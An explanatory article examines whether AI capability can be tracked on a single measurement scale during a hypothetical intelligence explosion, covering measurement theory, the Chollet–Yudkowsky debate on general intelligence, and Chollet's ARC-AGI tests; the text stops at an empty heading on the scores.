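# Whether intelligence can be tracked on a single scale during an intelligence explosion

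## What an intelligence explosion is, and what tracking one would require

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Better systems speed up the research, and if this feedback is strong enough, advances that would have taken years arrive within months. The idea goes back to the 1960s.

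Detecting an intelligence explosion requires comparing current progress with earlier progress, but researchers have never agreed on what to count. In a 2017 essay against the idea of an explosion, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised for particular kinds of problem. If he is right, it is unclear which number, if any, would show that an explosion had begun.

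### From Good's machine to a definition by pace

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out what Good left implicit, that the process repeats. One system creates a second, which is better at AI research and creates a third, and so on. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it for a larger and far more economical successor. He predicted an "explosive development in science", a claim about what the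 machines would produce.

Good's 1965 argument requires very little measurement. "Surpass" and "better" are comparisons, and because Good required superiority in every intellectual activity, the machine would come out ahead however we weighted algebra against poetry. Only "far behind" suggests a distance, and Good didn't quantify it. The argument also includes nothing about how long each round of improvement takes.

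*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as AI itself speeding up AI progress so sharply that advances which "would otherwise take years" arrive within "months or less". Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The speed-up comes from automating AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, including safety research. The paper concentrates on a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code without more or better chips. Developers can start using an improved AI system to develop the next one almost at once, whereas they have to wait for factories to produce new chips.

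This definition specifies a pace but no level of intelligence. If machines overtook people at everything over a century, Good's ultraintelligent machines would exist, but there might not have been an explosion in the 2026 sense. An explosion could also happen without producing such machines. Chan and colleagues allow that the resulting systems might be superhuman in some fields of science and still poor at handling physical objects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also describes the change as a compression of time, but applies it to technology at large, with decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development happening within years or months.

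The phrase "would otherwise take" makes the definition hard to apply, even though durations themselves are easy to measure. If someone could run history twice, once with AI doing AI research and once without, they could compare when each run produced the same system, and they wouldn't need a measure of intelligence. In practice, an observer has only one history and must compare this year's advances with different advances from earlier years. Claiming that one recent quarter held as much progress as a whole earlier year therefore means judging two unlike steps to be the same size. Chan and colleagues admit in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and leave it to future work.

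A more formal definition runs into the same difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software-driven explosion as a sustained rise in the growth rate of the level of AI technology while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. The rise must be sustained because a few fast months could be only a spurt. But Tadepalli notes that the level of technology "has no natural units".

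### Three questions, often asked as one

Disputes about tracking an intelligence explosion tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether intelligence is one quantity, whether one number can summarise a system's test scores, and whether that number would show an acceleration.

An index of AI progress may work even if intelligence is many things. Ord notes that even people who agree that intelligence is real and important disagree about which thing it is, but summarising test scores doesn't require settling that question. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Any set of scores has an average, but it is an open question whether the average is useful. An average of unlike things can be, as with a consumer price index, which combines the prices of rent, bread and train fares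 and shows both inflation and whether it is speeding up.

A single scale may fail to track an intelligence explosion even if intelligence is a single property. Hardness in minerals looks like a single property, and the Mohs scale ranks minerals on it from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. A benchmark with a maximum score of 100 per cent may rank every system correctly, but gains in the score will still shrink near the top, however fast the systems are improving. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, with no common unit to link the old scores to the new.

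### Order, intervals and ratios

The vocabulary for this comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, in which the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent. Three of his types matter here.

| Scale | Permitted changes to the numbers | Familiar case | Claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Mohs hardness | "Smarter than" |
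| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius, calendar dates | "Accelerating" |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, periods of time, kelvin | "A thousand times smarter" |

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which allow meaningful comparisons of differences but not of ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. The same two readings in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, so the ratio depends on the scale. Equal differences remain equal on both scales. The steps from 30 to 60 and from 60 to 90 degrees Celsius are each 54 degrees in Fahrenheit. A claim of acceleration requires comparing differences, because accelerating means taking larger steps in equal times.

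Suppose the best AI system scores 10, 20, 40 and 80 on an invented test, on four dates a year apart. The last two columns of the table replace these scores with other numbers in the same order.

| Year | Score | Logarithm of score | 100 − 500/score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.3 | 75 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.6 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 1.9 | 93.75 |

The raw scores accelerate, with gains of 10, 20 and 40. Their logarithms rise by a steady 0.3 a year, and progress in the last column tapers off. If the test shows only that each system is better than the one before, all three columns represent the results equally well, as does a column that reads 1, 2, 3, 4. A ranking alone therefore can't establish whether progress is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down.

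Tadepalli's definition requires more, because it concerns proportional growth. The raw scores double every year, so their growth rate is constant and they would not count as an explosion. But percentage growth depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 100 to every score makes the yearly growth rate rise from about 9 to 17 to 29 per cent.

Stevens proposed that a scale is not an interval scale if it serves its purpose just as well after someone squares every value. He thought that intelligence tests gave ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". The same worry applies to the statistical models that infer a hidden ability from right and wrong answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a dispute about these models. Critics point out that any order-preserving change to the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model.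 Defenders reply that odds are meaningful, so it makes sense to say that one student's odds of answering a class of questions correctly are double another's.

Thermometers avoided this problem because physicists could mark off equal steps independently, using equal expansions of volume. AI would need a counterpart, such as the hours of human work a task takes or the computing power a given performance requires. A ratio scale is even harder to establish. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which grades AI systems on sequence puzzles and uses a reference AI model to set their difficulty, describes what the evidence for one would look like. If the reference model is changed, all the measured abilities should change by a single common factor, as temperatures do between kelvin and rankine. The paper offers its own check of this only as a side investigation. For now, there is no agreed meaning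 for the claim that an AI is "a thousand times smarter" than a person.

Rough scales can still be useful. Stevens conceded that averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his categories as a guide to data analysis. A sudden break in a trend is also better evidence than a smooth upward curve. Someone can always straighten one curve by relabelling its scores. But if a dozen unrelated measures all turned upward in the same month, the relabelling would have to bend each of them at exactly the score it had reached that month, which would be hard to believe.

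Another approach is to measure something that already has units. Ord observes that much recent modelling replaces intelligence with computational efficiency, the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. A system that does the same work with half the computing is twice as efficient, which anyone can check. But Ord objects that such models describe an "efficiency explosion", in which AI labour keeps growing but need not become any cleverer. Tadepalli has a similar complaint about models that count research effort in a single unit, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A full measure of software progress would have to combine efficiency with capability, meaning what the systems can do at all, but Chan and colleagues call it frustratingly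 unclear how to trade one against the other.

### Jagged capability

AI systems often cannot be ranked by capability, though the examples so far have assumed they can. This is because their capability is jagged, meaning that a system excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find easier. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have autonomously found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. They also report that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

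Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, while system B scores 60 and 55. With equal weights, A wins by 60 to 57.5. If planning counts double, B wins by 56.7 to 50. B leads once planning carries more than about 55 per cent of the weight, and the scores don't determine what the weights should be. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) states that numbers can represent the relation "is at least as capable as" only if the relation obeys certain rules, such as transitivity (if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C). The relation must also hold in at least one direction between any two systems, and it doesn't hold in either direction between A and B until someone chooses weights.

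The choice of weights affects the measured pace of progress as well as the ranking. Suppose A's successors gain 2, 5 and 8 points in mathematics over three years, and 8, 5 and 2 points in planning. With equal weights, the average rises by 5 points every year. If mathematics counts double, the yearly gains are 4, 5 and 6 points, so progress appears to accelerate, whereas counting planning double gives 6, 5 and 4, a slowdown. This can happen even if both underlying scales are perfect interval scales.

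Human performance does not provide an obvious set of weights either. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) raises the objection that difficulty may work so differently for AI and humans that a common scale is "wishful thinking". A task that most people fail may be trivial for a machine, and vice versa.

For an intelligence explosion, though, some abilities matter more than others, because the feedback loop runs through AI R&D. Getting better at poetry, for example, would not help a system build its successor sooner. That is a reason to weight abilities by how much they contribute to the research, but even a weighted average may mislead. If research needs both mathematics and planning, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other, A's score of 30 in planning limits it however high it scores in mathematics. Tadepalli finds no common measure of how far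 AI has taken over that research, and each of the leading developers publishes different statistics.

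## Chollet's 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's objection would stand even if every developer published the same statistics. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he denied that intelligence is the sort of thing that could explode. He was already well known in the field for creating the neural network library Keras. The most detailed answer came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had argued for years that an explosion was possible. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he quotes and answers the essay passage by passage. He checks whether Chollet's reasons show that an explosion can't happen, but doesn't try to prove that one will.

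### The argument of the essay

Chollet starts from a version of Good's scenario in which the first machine, a "seed AI", is only slightly better than people at solving problems in general. He thinks this story treats intelligence as a property of an isolated brain. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he compares intelligence, seen this way, to the height of a building, which anyone can consider by itself. He thinks intelligence emerges from the interaction between a brain, a body and an environment.

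Chollet then claims that general intelligence doesn't exist, and cites a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, as proof. He argues that every intelligence we know of is specialised in a particular problem, such as being human or being an octopus. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He concludes that tuning the brain alone is as futile as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt to make the whole line produce more.

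People with extremely high IQs don't take over the world, so Chollet concludes that their circumstances hold them back rather than their brains. He also argues that most human intelligence is stored outside brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. Civilisation has long used these tools to build better tools, and he thinks the resulting progress has been roughly linear, because whenever one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

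Only the claims about specialisation bear on whether intelligence is one quantity. Bottlenecks could hold back an AI even if its intelligence could be measured on a single scale, and something with no single measure can still change very fast, as a city does in a boom.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. In their setup, each possible way of scoring a finite set of candidate answers counts as a separate problem. A search algorithm checks the candidates one at a time, without repeats, and the goal is to find a high score early. Averaged over all these problems with equal weight, all algorithms perform equally well, including one that picks at random. *Adams' Puddle*, by the blogger drjo, quotes a formulation in which better performance on one class of problems "is offset by performance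 over another class".

For example, suppose a rule predicts the third of three coin flips from the first two. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair is followed by heads in one and tails in another. The rules "repeat the last flip", "say the opposite of the last flip" and "always say heads" are each right in four of the eight. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the first two flips carry no information about the third, so no rule has a better than even chance of being right.

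Now suppose three heads turns up three times in eight, three tails equally often, and the other six sequences share the remaining quarter equally. "Repeat the last flip" is now right five times in six, "always say heads" half the time, and "say the opposite" one time in six. The theorem no longer applies, because the sequences aren't equally likely.

Chollet's summary of the theorem, that no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems, is accurate if it refers to an average that weights every problem equally. But the vast majority of problems in that average have no pattern, and nobody has ever needed to solve them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by the essay and described the theorem as a trivial statement about random instances of an optimisation problem. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion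 of the essay, made the same point, arguing that the result matters only where all data are equally likely, and that this doesn't seem to be true of our universe.

Chollet's use of the theorem also proves too much. On an equally weighted average over all possible problems, a human does no better than an octopus, and GPT-6 does no better than a random number generator. A test built on that average would give every system the same score, even during an intelligence explosion. A test can register progress only if it gives some problems more weight than others. The theorem thus doesn't rule out a scale of intelligence, but whoever builds one must choose the problems and their weights, which is the same difficulty that jagged capability raised in practice.

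### More and less general rules

Yudkowsky's own answer is that generality comes in degrees, relative to the kind of world we live in. His example is a coin of unknown bias. Suppose you know nothing about how often it lands heads and treat every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

and the odds of heads to tails are (M + 1) : (N + 1). This is Laplace's rule of succession. Before the first flip it gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it still gives tails 1/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads about 2/3.

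Yudkowsky compares Laplace's rule with a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed rule is correct from the start, but Laplace's rule gets close after a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, only Laplace's rule adapts. A person is more general still, because someone who sees heads-tails-tails repeating will soon predict each flip with near certainty, while Laplace's rule only settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads.

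The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It would do well in any world with a short enough description, but no real computer could run it.

Yudkowsky gives no scores for these rules, but a standard penalty, measured in bits, can be calculated for each flip. The lower the probability a rule assigned to the actual outcome, the larger the penalty. A 50–50 guess always receives a penalty of 1 bit, and a confident correct prediction receives nearly 0. The table gives the average penalty per flip in the long run, after the rules that can learn have done so.

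| Rule | Fair coin | 73% heads | 7% heads | Heads-tails-tails, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50–50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 73% heads | 1.17 | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.41 |
| Laplace's rule | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Laplace's rule plus pattern-spotting | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Laplace's rule does at least as well as the fixed 73 per cent rule in every column, and adding pattern-spotting never makes the results worse. This orders the methods from less to more general, however we weight the columns. The ordering answers Chollet's claim that intelligence makes sense only with respect to a specific problem, since the "problem" can be a very broad class.

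But we can't tell from the ranking how far apart the rules are. If the four kinds of coin are equally common, moving from the fixed rule to Laplace's saves 0.52 bits a flip and adding pattern-spotting saves another 0.23, so the first step is larger. If four in five coins follow the repeating pattern and the other kinds make up the rest, the steps are 0.50 and 0.73 bits, so the second is larger. Whether generality appears to be accelerating therefore depends on how common each kind of coin is.

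We can't always order the rules by generality either. The 73 per cent rule does better than the 50–50 rule on one coin and worse on the other three, so neither is more general. Yudkowsky claims an informal ordering only "for large enough milestones", such as the gap between an octopus and a person. An observer would need to compare successive AI models released a few months apart, which are much closer together than that.

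### LeCun, Hassabis and two meanings of "general"

The argument about specialisation returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

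LeCun's view is close to Chollet's. He says people feel general but are specialised, and gives the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. According to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had made much the same argument to an audience in Paris. There he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI of human-level breadth, a misnomer because human intelligence is specialised.

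Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, which he took to be what the no-free-lunch theorem means in practice. He argued that a brain is general because it approximates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that people invented chess even though they evolved for hunting and gathering.

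His distinction gives the word "general" a defensible meaning, but it is little use as a measure. An ordinary laptop with unlimited extra memory is also a Turing machine, and could run any learning program anyone will ever write. A system either has generality in this sense or lacks it, so progress in AI can't increase it. A 2005 laptop, a human and a modern AI system differ only in how much time, memory and data each needs. Those quantities have units, so the differences are again a matter of degree.

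LeCun and his co-authors continued the dispute in a 2026 paper, which The Decoder describes in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They say that a human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. This is true if we count all possible problems equally, but it has the same weakness as Chollet's use of the theorem. Their proposal to judge AI by how quickly and reliably it acquires new competence is more helpful for tracking progress, because at least the speed can be measured in hours.

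The quarrel had little to do with how good current systems were. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun and Hassabis separately said at Davos in January 2026 that current large language models weren't a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

### Bodies, culture and learning from scratch

Chollet uses the examples of the octopus and children without culture to argue that intelligence can't be separated from its setting. Yudkowsky grants that learning needs experience but disputes how much. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes although they never evolved to do either, and he expects that people at a console could also learn to steer an octopus-like robot. Children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could manage without them. The example of children without culture therefore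 doesn't show how much of human intelligence is stored in culture, or whether an engineer could design a mind that needed less of it.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations of games and teaching. AlphaGo Zero started with none of it and surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. He sees no strong reason why a more general successor couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning.

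There is reason for caution in generalizing from AlphaGo Zero, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Most research has none of these advantages. Language models also haven't acquired most of their skills the way AlphaGo Zero did. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes an industry in which at least hundreds of human experts write example answers and marking schemes for each skill the models learn. This is closer to Chollet's picture of intelligence drawn from a culture, and it supports him on where the models' skills came from. But it doesn't establish a limit on how fast AI systems could acquire more, particularly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers.

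### What very intelligent people can't do

Chollet's argument from high IQ is about bottlenecks. In the podcast interview, he says many people today are probably as gifted as Einstein but have not made comparable discoveries because they never came across the right problem at the right time. If intelligence isn't the bottleneck, increasing it won't produce an explosion.

Aaronson responded, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky adds that human brains differ very little from one another. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his career is weak evidence about what a machine with such advantages could do. Yudkowsky suggests comparing humans with chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but we would have been wrong to conclude that no human could reach the Moon.

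IQ is also a poor guide here because it expresses a person's rank within the human population. Scores average 100, and on the usual convention a score of 200 would be rarer than one person in ten billion, so higher scores don't correspond to any actual people. We therefore can't learn much about intelligence beyond the human range by imagining an AI with an IQ of 300, or from the failure of high-IQ humans to conquer the world.

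The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains how individuals have changed history. But he thinks that simulating a population of average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate science. This argument is enough to challenge Chollet's conclusion, and it relies only on headcount and speed, which can be measured without a scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky similarly guesses that AI researchers who think a thousand times faster might still make progress 50 times faster, even though they would have to wait for experiments. Neither offers evidence for the size of the effect.

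Chollet would reply that civilisation, not any single mind, designs AI, and that better AI will merely join the collective effort. Yudkowsky answers that a large group doesn't always outperform one strong player, since Garry Kasparov won a 1999 chess game against a worldwide team of thousands who coordinated online. Chess favours his argument, because each side makes only one move at a time, which leaves extra players little work to divide. In any case, an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it doesn't require a single mind. It would count if AI systems sped up the whole collective effort enough.

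By 2026 the bottleneck argument had become a dispute about the economy. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, Noah Smith notes that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old math problem, while employment and daily life had barely changed. Some writers blamed regulation and other frictions, while others suspected that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. A largely unchanged economy fits either explanation. It is also weak evidence about the pace of AI research, which could accelerate inside a few companies long before daily life changed.

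### Whether science has advanced in a straight line

Chollet's main evidence for bottlenecks is the history of science. He says progress in "our problem-solving abilities" has been "measurably linear", even though civilisation has been improving its own tools throughout. He gives the example of physics, which he says progressed about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

This claim is hard to reconcile with the first half of the essay. Plotting problem-solving ability as a straight line requires an interval scale, and if that ability exists only relative to particular problems, it is unclear what the vertical axis of Chollet's graph could be.

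In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet warns against measuring scientific progress by counting papers and patents, which mostly reflect how many people work in science. He prefers the measure used in a study by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or more. The total significance of each period's discoveries stayed roughly flat in physics, biology and medicine, while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

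The essay is right to distinguish effort from output, which people who track AI often confuse. The ratings are less reliable. Adding them assumes that two discoveries rated 4 are worth as much as one rated 8. Experts may also judge each discovery by the expectations of its own period, in which case the graph would stay flat even if science were speeding up.

Yudkowsky calls the general claim that self-improving systems grow linearly "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale". World output has grown exponentially over long periods, but someone who counts each doubling of output as one equal step of progress can accept the figures and still call progress linear. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has not accelerated in recent history, and blames bureaucracy. Barak thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use each advance to make the next. All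 three are judging the same history without a shared measure of progress that could settle the disagreement.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made a claim similar to Chollet's but drawn the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Exponentially growing resources would then produce linearly growing intelligence, just as Chollet says of science. But Altman adds that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so on his account linear growth in intelligence still amounts to an explosion. Altman also assumes an interval scale, as Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objected in December 2026.

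Chollet's explanation for the straight line also weakens it as a forecast. He suggests that society adjusts its spending on research to keep progress at the pace it expects, and that when progress slows, easy discoveries accumulate until someone makes them. If so, the pace partly reflects how much research people chose to fund, and we can't infer from the record what would happen if AI suddenly made research very cheap.

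Chollet's more general argument is that "exponential progress triggers exponential friction". He imagines a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. If dropped through the air, it would still reach a top speed, but it would accelerate first, perhaps violently. Chollet allows that self-improving systems may follow an S-shaped curve, and the first half of such a curve can look like an explosion. Whether the steep part compresses years of progress into months depends on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast research effort grows. Chollet describes his own view as an intuition, not a proof. One LessWrong commenter thought the section on bottlenecks made the essay's only valid argument.

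Chollet also says that self-improvement is ordinary, since robots help to make better robots and money makes more money. Yudkowsky replies that a nuclear chain reaction is a feedback loop too, and that the speed of the loop is what matters. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, sides with Chollet here, stressing that people have long used AI to improve AI. The essay was prompted by an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Sceptics countered that the company's spending on computing was growing faster still, which applies Chollet's complaint about science to a single firm.

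### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet still thought intelligence could be measured. Two years after the essay, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) called for a definition that would allow comparisons between two systems and with humans. He proposed skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In a remark that appears in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he distinguishes intelligence, which is a process, from skill, which the process produces.

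He has since argued that this efficiency has a ceiling. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet mocks the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000 and writes that "intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. According to Towell, Chollet thinks that humans are already close to the bound, and that machines' advantages in speed and memory are separate from intelligence and mostly available to people through tools.

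This position is more careful than the 2017 essay's, since a conversion ratio is a quantity, even if a bounded one. Towell objects that the best possible ratio depends on which problems a system will face, so a mind close to the best ratio for the problems of human ancestors may be far from it on other problems. This in effect turns the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet invoked in 2017, against his later position. Towell's example is protein structure, which DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts from the interactions of thousands of components that nobody could hold in mind at once.

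Whether an improvement is "marginal" also depends on the scale. A system that improves from 90 to 99 per cent of the optimum has raised its ratio by a tenth but cut the waste by a factor of ten. A limit on efficiency also doesn't set a limit on output. Heat engines have a maximum possible efficiency, yet the total power of the world's engines grew enormously as people built more and bigger ones. AI research could similarly accelerate because companies ran more copies of a system, or ran them faster, even if each copy learned no more efficiently than before.

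Something like this may already have happened. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet says that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he had earlier complained that the pursuit of ever larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and intelligence. Patel also doubts that models have become much more efficient learners, and attributes most of their gains to more and better data. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 20 trillion would be 100,000 times as much as a person takes in.

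The comparison is rough, because it leaves out what people see and touch and whatever evolution built into their brains. But if Chollet and Patel are right, AI systems went from school exercises to open problems in mathematics while their intelligence, by Chollet's definition, hardly changed. A measure of that intelligence could stay almost flat through an explosion of the kind Chan and colleagues describe.

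## Chollet's own measure of intelligence and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new. In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1 per cent on the latest version, and in September one model scored 99.9 per cent. Either the models became much better learners in six months, or something else raised the scores.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

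In his 2019 paper, Chollet starts from a weakness of ordinary benchmarks. If developers know the task in advance, they can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of it or by training on unlimited examples. Neither method shows that the system could learn a different task. His definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency therefore takes into account how far the tasks require a system to generalise, as well as its prior knowledge and practice. In simplified form, his formula is

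intelligence over a scope = average over its tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scope | The set of tasks on which we compare systems |
| Value | How much we care about reaching the required skill at a task |
| Skill | The level of performance that counts as solving the task |
| Difficulty | The share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's starting knowledge supplies |
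| Priors | The share of the solution that the system has before training |
| Experience | The relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the size of the solution |

Chollet measures the last three relative to the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task, so we can add priors to experience. Experience can exceed 1 because information that a slow learner fails to absorb is counted again the next time it appears. The full formula also averages over possible courses of training, and a course that never gets the system to the required skill level adds nothing.

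Suppose that systems A and B learn the same game to the same standard, and that value times skill is 1 for both. The third row of the table describes B after its developer has built in most of the solution.

| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Intelligence at this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B with built-in knowledge | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

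A and B end up equally skilled, but A is three times as intelligent at this task because it needed a third of the information. If B is given built-in knowledge, it needs less practice than A and would seem the better learner to anyone who looked only at practice. Under the formula, however, B's intelligence falls because it had little left to work out.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests and didn't claim it was the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that everything we mean by "intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

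### One number for each scope

The formula gives no number until someone has chosen the tasks, the required skill and the values. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who sprint well tend to swim well too, so we could calculate a general fitness factor, but even the fittest athlete couldn't function on the surface of Venus. He therefore rejects attempts to place all intelligence on "a single absolute scale" and proposes human tasks as the frame of reference. He also accepts the point that critics of his 2017 essay made about the no-free-lunch theorem.

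Chollet rejects a universal scale but not measurement. If the tasks, skill levels and values stay fixed, "twice as efficient" has a definite meaning, and we can ask whether efficiency is growing faster than before. The answer might differ for another scope of tasks. Chollet saw no reason in 2019 to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound, so the measure could in principle track progress beyond the human level.

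Chollet's formula counts only information. A system would get the same score if it learned from the same examples a thousand times faster or with a thousandth of the electricity. Chollet mentions time, energy and computing as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add. These matter a great deal for an intelligence explosion, which is defined by faster research.

### What the tests require

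Each task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling each enclosed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Rules differ from task to task, so memorising one doesn't help with the next.

The tasks avoid language and school knowledge so that people and machines can be compared more fairly. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that humans seem to be born with. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but makes the rules harder, often by combining several. Its designers dropped every task that fewer than two people had solved in testing (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

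ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment how the game works and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because every action gives the player experience with the game, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest of the three tests to Chollet's formula.

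The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the 48 per cent is an average across testers and also depends on how many moves each one needed.

### The scores

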